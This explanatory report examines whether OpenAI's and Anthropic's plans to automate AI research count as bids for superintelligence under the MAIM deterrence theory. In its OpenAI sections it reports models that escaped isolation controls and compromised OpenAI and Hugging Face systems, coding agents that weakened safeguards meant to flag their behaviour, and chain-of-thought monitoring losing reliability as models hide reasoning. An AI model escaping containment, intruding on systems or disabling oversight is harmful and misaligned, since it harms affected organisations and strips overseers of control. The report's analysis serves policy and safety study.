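# AI companies' plans to automate AI research, and whether they count as bids for superintelligence

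## What mutual AI deterrence counts as a bid for superintelligence

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies have said publicly that they want to automate this work, and some have set dates. The companies usually call the end point recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. Automating research is a way for companies to make better products faster, but it is also a security concern for governments, because a country whose AI systems could improve themselves might pull far ahead of every other country in military and economic power.

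In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that rival states would not let this happen. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

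The three authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks explained the choice of word on the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). He said that people keep redefining artificial general intelligence, and that some use it for a system that merely matches a typical person at digital tasks. A system far better than the world's experts at everything, including weapons research, would plausibly upset relations between states as soon as it existed. A superintelligence bid is a state's attempt to gain lasting dominance over its rivals by building superintelligence first. Whether a company's plan to automate its own research counts as one depends on which actions states threaten to punish under the theory, and why.

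### Why rivals would not stand by

The Center for AI Safety summarized the argument in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. It said that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and undermine everyone's security.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that keeps control of a superintelligence would be dangerous because it could develop what they call superweapons. Some of these would let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure. Others would remove nuclear deterrence, such as missile defences good enough to stop an enemy's retaliation, and would give their owner what they call a strategic monopoly. The argument does not depend on predicting the right weapon, because superintelligence would speed up all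 later military research, and a state that alone possessed it could keep producing surprises. Promising peaceful use would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observed in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

If the state loses control of its AI, its own allies are in danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed automated research effort with the safeguards of 2025 would probably end in loss of control, partly because nobody can rehearse the later stages at scale without risking disaster. They also expect rivalry to make leaders reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials worried about falling behind in AI might accept a risk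 of ten per cent or more, over 30,000 times Compton's figure.

A decision tree in the paper follows an American state project to build superintelligence. If China does not sabotage the project, one of the two countries gets ahead. If the leader's automated research escapes control, everyone dies. If the leader keeps control and obtains a superweapon, it crushes its rival. If it keeps control but obtains no superweapon, the balance of power hardly shifts, but the rival treats the bid for monopoly as a grave escalation. China therefore has a motive to act early on every branch.

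Domination is the more doubtful half of the dilemma. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that even a superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power. He notes that command systems can stay cut off from outside networks, and that an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. He adds that the threat depends on the gap in capability, so a country that keeps close behind the leader has little to fear. Delaney still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

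Deterrence also requires that a frightened rival be able to act against the project it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it can, because frontier AI depends on enormous above-ground datacenters. Burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, push spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and leave the site exposed during the years of construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

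*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder of possible responses, from least to most severe: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacenters, and wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. It describes physical strikes as probably unnecessary. The paper recommends that every government know the ladder in advance, so that none mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that datacenters be far from cities and that states reach understandings not to fortify them. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences to keep deterrence stable.

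A bid is worth making only if the prize, multiplied by the chance of finishing the project, exceeds the cost. MAIM deters bids by lowering that chance, since a state that expects sabotage before completion has less reason to begin. The threat is to interrupt the project rather than to take revenge, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it therefore matters little whether the victim could retaliate or even identify the saboteur.

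The same calculation is also the theory's weakest point, because if the prize is permanent dominance, a small chance of success may justify the attempt. David Abecassis pressed this objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it, since developers can resume from an earlier version of a model. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but AI development never halted. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that the threat of attack changes little because a state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose to an attack.

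Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it is imperfect. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and threats tied to the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones. That is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if protection against cyberattack and other sabotage succeeded, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

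Delaney multiplies his 70% by a 60% chance that China, fearing such a loss of power, would delay American AI by at least six months, and by a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. That gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that an informed outsider can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the far more confident claim that MAIM is already the default condition between AI powers. A commenter on Hendrycks's online summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, complained that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the line that MAIM draws, which is partly a forecast of what governments will tolerate and partly a proposal for what they should tolerate.

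### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". As early as 1951, Alan Turing suggested that a machine with human capabilities would soon surpass people, and I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine redesigns itself in a rapid cycle. Older accounts of recursive self-improvement describe a single AI editing itself, whereas an intelligence recursion involves a population of AIs that together design the next generation, with minimal human oversight.

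In assisted AI research, by contrast, AI systems may do much of the work while people set the directions and judge the results. The authors give no percentage to mark this difference, and it would be hard to set one because the difference depends on who makes the decisions. A laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code could still be doing assisted research, while one where fewer AIs chose their own experiments and approved their own successors would be closer to a recursion.

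The paper imagines an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human and is copied 10,000 times. By simple multiplication, the copies would equal a million human researchers, though the paper doesn't give that figure. It then assumes a speedup of only tenfold, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues are cautious in assuming that a million researchers would speed up research only tenfold. They introduce the tenfold figure with "even if", so their conclusion is meant to hold when most of the extra labour achieves nothing. They do not explain why so much labour would be wasted. A plausible guess is that experiments need chips and time however fast the researchers think, and that a million researchers would often repeat one another's work. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, so a million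 would be about 5,000 times as many. If returns diminish at a steady rate, a tenfold speedup from a 5,000-fold increase means that each doubling of the workforce raises the pace by only about 20%.

Even this modest return could turn a small lead into a very large one. Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford had objected to MAIM on the grounds that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive advantage unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could put the leader too far ahead to catch. Suppose the gap is six months and only the leader starts a recursion, which speeds up its progress tenfold. After a year, the leader has made ten years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown to nine and a half years. This assumes that the follower neither starts its own recursion nor steals the leader's models. Delaney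 thinks theft could keep the gap small even deep into an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that recursive AI improvement could let the first mover outpace its rivals even if it fell well short of an intelligence explosion, and that the advantage might last for years.

An appendix to the paper lists fully autonomous AI research among several critical capabilities, along with expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. These three play different roles in the theory. Hendrycks told Frazier that he would not expect virology capabilities to provoke sabotage between superpowers, which would have a reason to cooperate because the main danger comes from terrorists and other rogue actors. Some forms of cyber capability might provoke sabotage. Automated research differs from both because it could lead to all the other capabilities and to superintelligence.

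Hendrycks and Khoja call a recursion "a specific activity worth deterring", and say that sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs autonomously engineering their successors. This is the closest MAIM comes to a red line, a threshold whose crossing should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Critics dispute how usable it is. MIRI finds it imprecise and possibly too late, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see it being crossed. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had trouble even defining self-improvement. The dispute was continuing in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited several of the main critics.

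### Four tests for a destabilizing project

MAIM is meant to deter only "destabilizing" AI projects, which Hendrycks and colleagues separate from acceptable use, such as ordinary commercial services. They urge states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI and to manufacture chips at home. On the podcast, Hendrycks said he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily. He wanted states to shift their rivalry to robotics, AI chips and drones, where a lead is valuable but does not threaten anyone's survival.

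No single passage in the paper defines a destabilizing project. In the closest one, a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Combined with the passages on recursion and bids for dominance, this suggests four tests for any case: how autonomous the research is, what it aims at, whether a state is behind it, and whether a rival would find the risk unacceptable. These tests are an interpretation of the paper, which doesn't list them, and its authors might weigh them differently.

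The test of autonomy comes from the definition of a recursion. A project counts as assisted if people still choose the research questions and decide which results to trust, however much labour it has automated. The definition does not cover the wide range of arrangements between assisted and autonomous research, such as a system that works unsupervised for a week and then reports to a human.

The paper's repeated references to bids, monopoly and dominance make a project's aim relevant. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece published the week the paper was released, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States should threaten retaliation against destabilizing projects, "especially those aiming for superintelligence". The word "especially" suggests that this aim makes a project worse but isn't strictly necessary for a threat of retaliation. Hendrycks's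 online summary adds that rivals will not sit idle if an actor is openly seeking a decisive strategic advantage. A company that wants cheaper software engineering could therefore be treated differently from a government that wants to dictate terms to the world, even if their research is similar.

The actor in the theory is nearly always a state. MAIM is a response to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and the paper's extended analysis is of a government project. Companies fit the theory awkwardly, though the paper says that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", and Delaney notes that private firms make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. The example of the huge fleet is also ambiguous, since Hendrycks and Khoja place it "in a rival state" without saying who owns it.

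The other tests concern the project itself, but the rival's judgement depends on what a foreign government believes, given whatever intelligence it has. Because the test covers "any rival", the most nervous capable rival sets the threshold, and a project that China would tolerate is still at risk if Russia would not. Delaney suspects that this rival could be Russia, which has more reason than China to interfere because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. A rival's judgement can also soften. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might accept an attempt at superintelligence under "more agreeable conditions", such as clear sharing of the benefits or a multilateral project, though he placed that much later. The paper likewise says that any recursion humanity attempts should take place in a controlled environment, after extensive preparation and without extreme competitive pressure.

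How much each test should count depends on whether the rival fears domination or loss of control. A government that fears domination will care a good deal about aim and state backing, since a company selling software may have neither the wish nor the means to subdue other countries. One that fears loss of control has little reason to ask about either and will care about autonomy instead, because an escaped superintelligence would be as dangerous from a well-meaning private laboratory as from a defence ministry. The theory relies on both fears, so it doesn't clearly settle whether a private company that automates its research for commercial reasons is making a bid for superintelligence.

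### Plans and activities

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If they are right, that is evidence of the companies' intentions. But a company crosses the line only when its AIs are in fact designing the next generation with almost nobody directing them, so an announcement alone cannot cross it. A company may publish a date and miss it, or reach the date with a system that still works under human supervision, which would be assisted research by the paper's definition. It may also begin a recursion without having announced anything.

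A company's plan still matters for deterrence, because deterrence has to work before the act. On the podcast, Hendrycks said the critical moment is when a state is about to start a process that might give it superintelligence a year later. The paper warns that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they still can. A foreign government that reads a company's timetable may therefore revise its estimate of the risk well before any recursion begins, and the timetable may also reveal some of the company's aims. But the timetable doesn't measure how autonomous the company's AI systems are. To judge that, a rival would need to know what the systems can already do without help, and some companies have begun to publish figures on this.

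## OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a timetable for automating AI research and two detailed reports on its progress. In October 2025 it set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first goal. It now defines both systems as working under people, whereas MAIM is meant specifically to deter fully autonomous research.

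### The goals and their definitions

OpenAI had the ambition to automate AI research before it set dates for doing so. The Information, a technology news outlet, described AI that improves itself through research as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist* summarizes a 2025 interview with the journal *Nature* in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said he expected AI to produce original research by the end of the decade.

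Pachocki presented a schedule on 28 October 2025, in a livestream that OpenAI titled "Built to benefit everyone". The company had just become a public benefit corporation, which made it easier to raise money. He said the intern should significantly speed up the work of human researchers, The Decoder reported. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* reports that he described the 2028 system as able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a little more careful about the date for the intern, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling "plausible".

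Over the following months, OpenAI's staff began to describe their own models as somewhat like colleagues. Many of these remarks were about Codex, the company's coding agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

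OpenAI made the formal announcement on 6 September 2026 in its report *Research acceleration* (2026). The report defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That is consistent with calling the system an intern, but it makes the milestone a weak sign of autonomy.

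OpenAI defines the automated AI researcher due in 2028 as a system that works "under human supervision" to advance both deep learning and alignment. Deep learning is the method behind today's AI models, and alignment is the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. The company says such a system would enable repeated improvements.

This wording is more cautious than Pachocki's in 2025. The two descriptions could fit the same system, since a person might approve a project that the AI then carried out alone. But they suggest different divisions of labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 2028 researcher as one that would set its own research questions, which people still do, according to OpenAI's September report.

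### How much of the research agents do

OpenAI's clearest figures are on the use of agents, but they are the least informative about research. The company values usage at the prices it charges outside customers. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the second report's October figures as $2,400 a day at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

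Median spending had therefore roughly quadrupled in about two months. Some researchers had switched to more expensive models and the agents had changed, so researchers were not necessarily getting four times as much done. OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure engineers in its research organization as researchers.

The company also tracks how long agents run. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or about 46 hours a day. Running time is a poor guide to output, since an agent that spends all night failing to fix a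 bug runs far longer than one that fixes it in ten minutes.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to estimate how long each delegated task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human help. By that measure, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

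These are large gains in seven months, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That made sense for measurement, but research often has no clear right answer, so the excluded tasks may have been among the hardest to automate.

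The agents' success rates varied widely by task. EconoTimes reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The help seems to matter in practice. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

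In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that agents make each person at least two-thirds more productive. The implied gain is much smaller if extra researchers add little. The tenfold speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that doubling the workforce raises the pace of research by about 20%, and with those returns the survey answer implies a gain of only about 15%. The question was also hypothetical, and the respondents had come to rely on the tools.

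Researchers outside OpenAI have looked for an effect on the models themselves. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's data on 13 models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested how well each model predicted a fixed set of material from the company's codebase. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

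AI assistance could explain part of the acceleration, but so could larger training runs, and the curve alone does not show how much either contributed. A sevenfold change in this measure also does not mean that research is going seven times as fast.

The most relevant evidence on autonomy is who decides what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents wrote more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. This measure probably understates the agents' influence on decisions, because a choice that determines a month's work may take one sentence, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

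In interviews for the November report, staff criticized the agents' research taste, meaning their judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and complained of "AI slop". The Rundown AI reported that they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. The interviews cannot show how often agents made such contributions, but they suggest that agents had begun to help with ideas as well as labour.

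### The July pause

OpenAI interrupted some of this work in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper published in October, the company had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they also compromised systems there.

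On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that provides models with isolated workspaces during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Some research resumed under stronger controls. Reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, the company's most advanced, also continued until 6 August, but most of their computing power went to testing the new safeguards.

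OpenAI imposed a different restriction on 7 August, moving work on Astra to more secure facilities when early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model with such capabilities can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September.

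In the week after the August restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

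OpenAI concluded that when new controls block one use of computing power, it naturally shifts to other uses, and that discussions about the pace of AI should take this into account. The July pause reduced training, at least for a time, but the August restriction mostly moved training to other models. That may still reduce the danger if those models are less capable, but limiting one model does not guarantee a slower research programme.

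### Pachocki's essay

On the day of the September report, OpenAI also published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results had made him strongly expect that AI progress could continue at its current speed into RSI. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones and to drive more and more of their own development. He also fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

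Pachocki's reason for pursuing RSI anyway dates from around 2017, when OpenAI found that its systems kept improving as it gave them more computing power. The company concluded that it could stay at the frontier only by obtaining far more computing power than it had planned and concentrating on methods that would use it. Pachocki regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. Automated research would be a more dramatic version of this, because computing power would then produce the research as well as the models. OpenAI therefore directs its research towards RSI, which he believes is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". The company thinks it could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but it has prioritised RSI and automated alignment research, which it considers more urgent.

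This argument about competition gives any company that wants to remain among the leaders a reason to automate its research. But Pachocki writes that he does not think greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for the field as a whole, especially in the short term, even though the current path leads there. He also writes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure against other AI. He calls this the strongest case for training smarter models quickly, but warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

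Much of the essay explains why Pachocki thinks the risk is serious. Developers cannot fully explain how their systems work, and the results of large training runs sometimes surprise them. A model may learn good behaviour in training and fail to carry it over to new situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had learned. Developers can also try to give a model good values through the text it learns from, but he thinks that enough training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

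OpenAI's main safeguard has been to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The company avoids rewarding or penalizing this text in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix private reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out.

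He sees two ways to respond and favours combining them: steering automated research towards better alignment and monitoring while keeping people involved, and coordinating a slowdown until there is more confidence in those methods. He wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI staff also joined a July 2026 appeal to the US government to help pace automated AI development.

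### Conditions on going further

OpenAI's official position is close to its chief scientist's. In its September report, OpenAI acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. It gave several reasons to build useful automated researchers, including cheaper AI and faster safety work, but added that these do not necessarily make rapid RSI worth pursuing. Three days later, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely".

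In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, OpenAI had already called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached RSI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

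OpenAI also wants the law to require companies, itself included, to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Its June policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), sets out how this would work in the United States. Companies would publish reports on how they track their progress, with sensitive details removed. They would share suitable measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing advanced AI, and independent assessors would check them periodically. CAISI would then advise policymakers and coordinate with national security agencies. OpenAI argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI development.

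Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. A critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. For example, tracking progress towards RSI requires a reliable way to measure it, and OpenAI concedes in the blueprint that policymakers don't have one. Any legal duty to report such progress would at first depend largely on the companies' own measures.

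### Whether a supervised researcher would be an intelligence recursion

OpenAI currently does assisted research. It wrote in September that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. Its success rates and the interviews with its staff support this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see such work as the early stages of a self-improvement loop and others see it as people using tools. Under the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, neither interpretation makes the work a recursion, because people are still making the main decisions.

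The 2028 researcher would not be a recursion either if its supervisors choose its questions and can reject its results. But OpenAI's definition does not specify which decisions people would still make, so "supervision" could also describe a person who reads a weekly summary and approves whatever the system recommends.

Even sincere supervision gets harder as the amount of work grows. With 46 hours of agent running time per researcher, someone who spent an eight-hour day checking it would have about ten minutes for each hour of running time. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a million AI researchers. If about 200 people supervised them, each person would have less than six seconds a day to check each AI's output. People would have to check samples and leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems.

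That makes the autonomy test depend on the safeguards that Pachocki considers unreliable. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If people approved more and more work they could not examine, a project could therefore move from assisted research to something close to a recursion without anyone deciding that it should.

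Whether OpenAI's wider aim of RSI would count as a bid for superintelligence depends on what the company means by the term, which it has used in at least two ways. In the June blueprint, OpenAI described RSI as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and said it already saw early signs of it. Ordinary assisted research fits that description. In September, Lehane described fully autonomous RSI as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI, and said this was not happening. He also wrote that agents doing several days' worth of a researcher's work were not RSI, though they showed where things were heading.

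Lehane's version is an intelligence recursion, though he doesn't call it that. If OpenAI reached full RSI in that sense, it would cross MAIM's line, even if the resulting models were well aligned. It is less clear whether Pachocki's version counts as a recursion, because he wants to automate the research while keeping people in the improvement loop. OpenAI seems to be working towards a recursion or something close to it, and has said it will proceed to full RSI only if it can do so safely. No outside body can yet enforce that condition.

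The test of aim gives a mixed result. OpenAI says it wants to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and give everyone a "personal AGI", and Pachocki warns against extreme concentrations of power. None of this resembles a plan to subdue other countries. But the company expects to build machines that surpass people in many respects, and it is automating research partly to stay at the frontier. A rival that objects to superintelligence itself, regardless of who owns it or why, would be little reassured that OpenAI aims to stay ahead of other companies rather than dominate other states.

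OpenAI is a private company, so it does not clearly meet the test of state backing, but it does have ties to the American government. OpenAI (2026) lists the Department of Energy and national laboratories among its research partners, and in its June blueprint it urges Washington to tighten export controls and protect "America's compute advantage". These ties fall well short of a government project to build superintelligence, but they could make it harder for a foreign government to treat OpenAI's lead as purely commercial.

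It is harder to say how a rival would judge the risk. The July pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop training when its safeguards fail, but a government that fears loss of control would also notice that the models broke out before the pause. It would also read in the chief scientist's essay that he doubts any laboratory can responsibly keep up full speed for much longer, and that OpenAI is directing its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

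## Anthropic: forecasts of self-improvement and the aim of a lasting lead

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, is also automating its research. In essays published since October 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he wants democracies to get ahead of China in AI and use the lead for military superiority. He thinks the lead might last because AI can help to build better AI. These essays are more direct evidence on the test of aim than a product timetable, which can show when a company hopes to finish a system but rarely covers which countries should end up stronger as a result.

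### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Amodei first set out the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Its worst adversaries would become more and more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition.

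Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their superiority into a durable advantage, which he called an "eternal 1991" after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The advantage was to last mainly because the coalition would keep growing, and self-improvement played almost no part. In a footnote, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

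Three months later he gave a different reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released cheap models that came close to the best American ones, and in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) Amodei argued that this made restrictions on chip sales more important. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have AI smarter than almost all humans, and China might take the lead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, he wrote, this temporary lead might become durable. He added that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits for science and medicine.

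Hendrycks and colleagues fear an intelligence recursion for the same reason, that the first mover could get too far ahead to catch. They conclude that rivals will sabotage the leader, while Amodei concludes that democracies should take the lead.

By January 2026 Amodei was more confident that the feedback loop mattered. Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he estimated that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. He warned of a "runaway advantage" for whoever led at that point and wrote that the leader must not be an authoritarian country. He also doubted that nuclear weapons would protect a country without such AI, since an adversary that had it might learn to find submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. *Superintelligence Strategy* reaches its idea of a strategic monopoly by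 similar reasoning.

In the essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a competent official would call it the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever. An adviser in Beijing could easily reach the same conclusion about such a "country" in an American datacenter.

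Anthropic made a similar argument as a company in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026). The paper puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and proposes to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by having the United States tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this process to speed up as models do more of the research. The paper says the result would be "a durable lead in AI itself".

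Anthropic doesn't estimate how fast such a lead would grow. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that a recursion speeds up research tenfold, and that the follower starts its own recursion on reaching the point where the leader began. On those assumptions, by the time the follower's recursion starts, a leader that began 12 months ahead would have made ten years of progress at the old pace. A 24-month lead would give twenty years, and a four-month lead a little over three. Model theft would shrink these numbers, but they show why a rival might care whether Anthropic's policy succeeds before a recursion begins.

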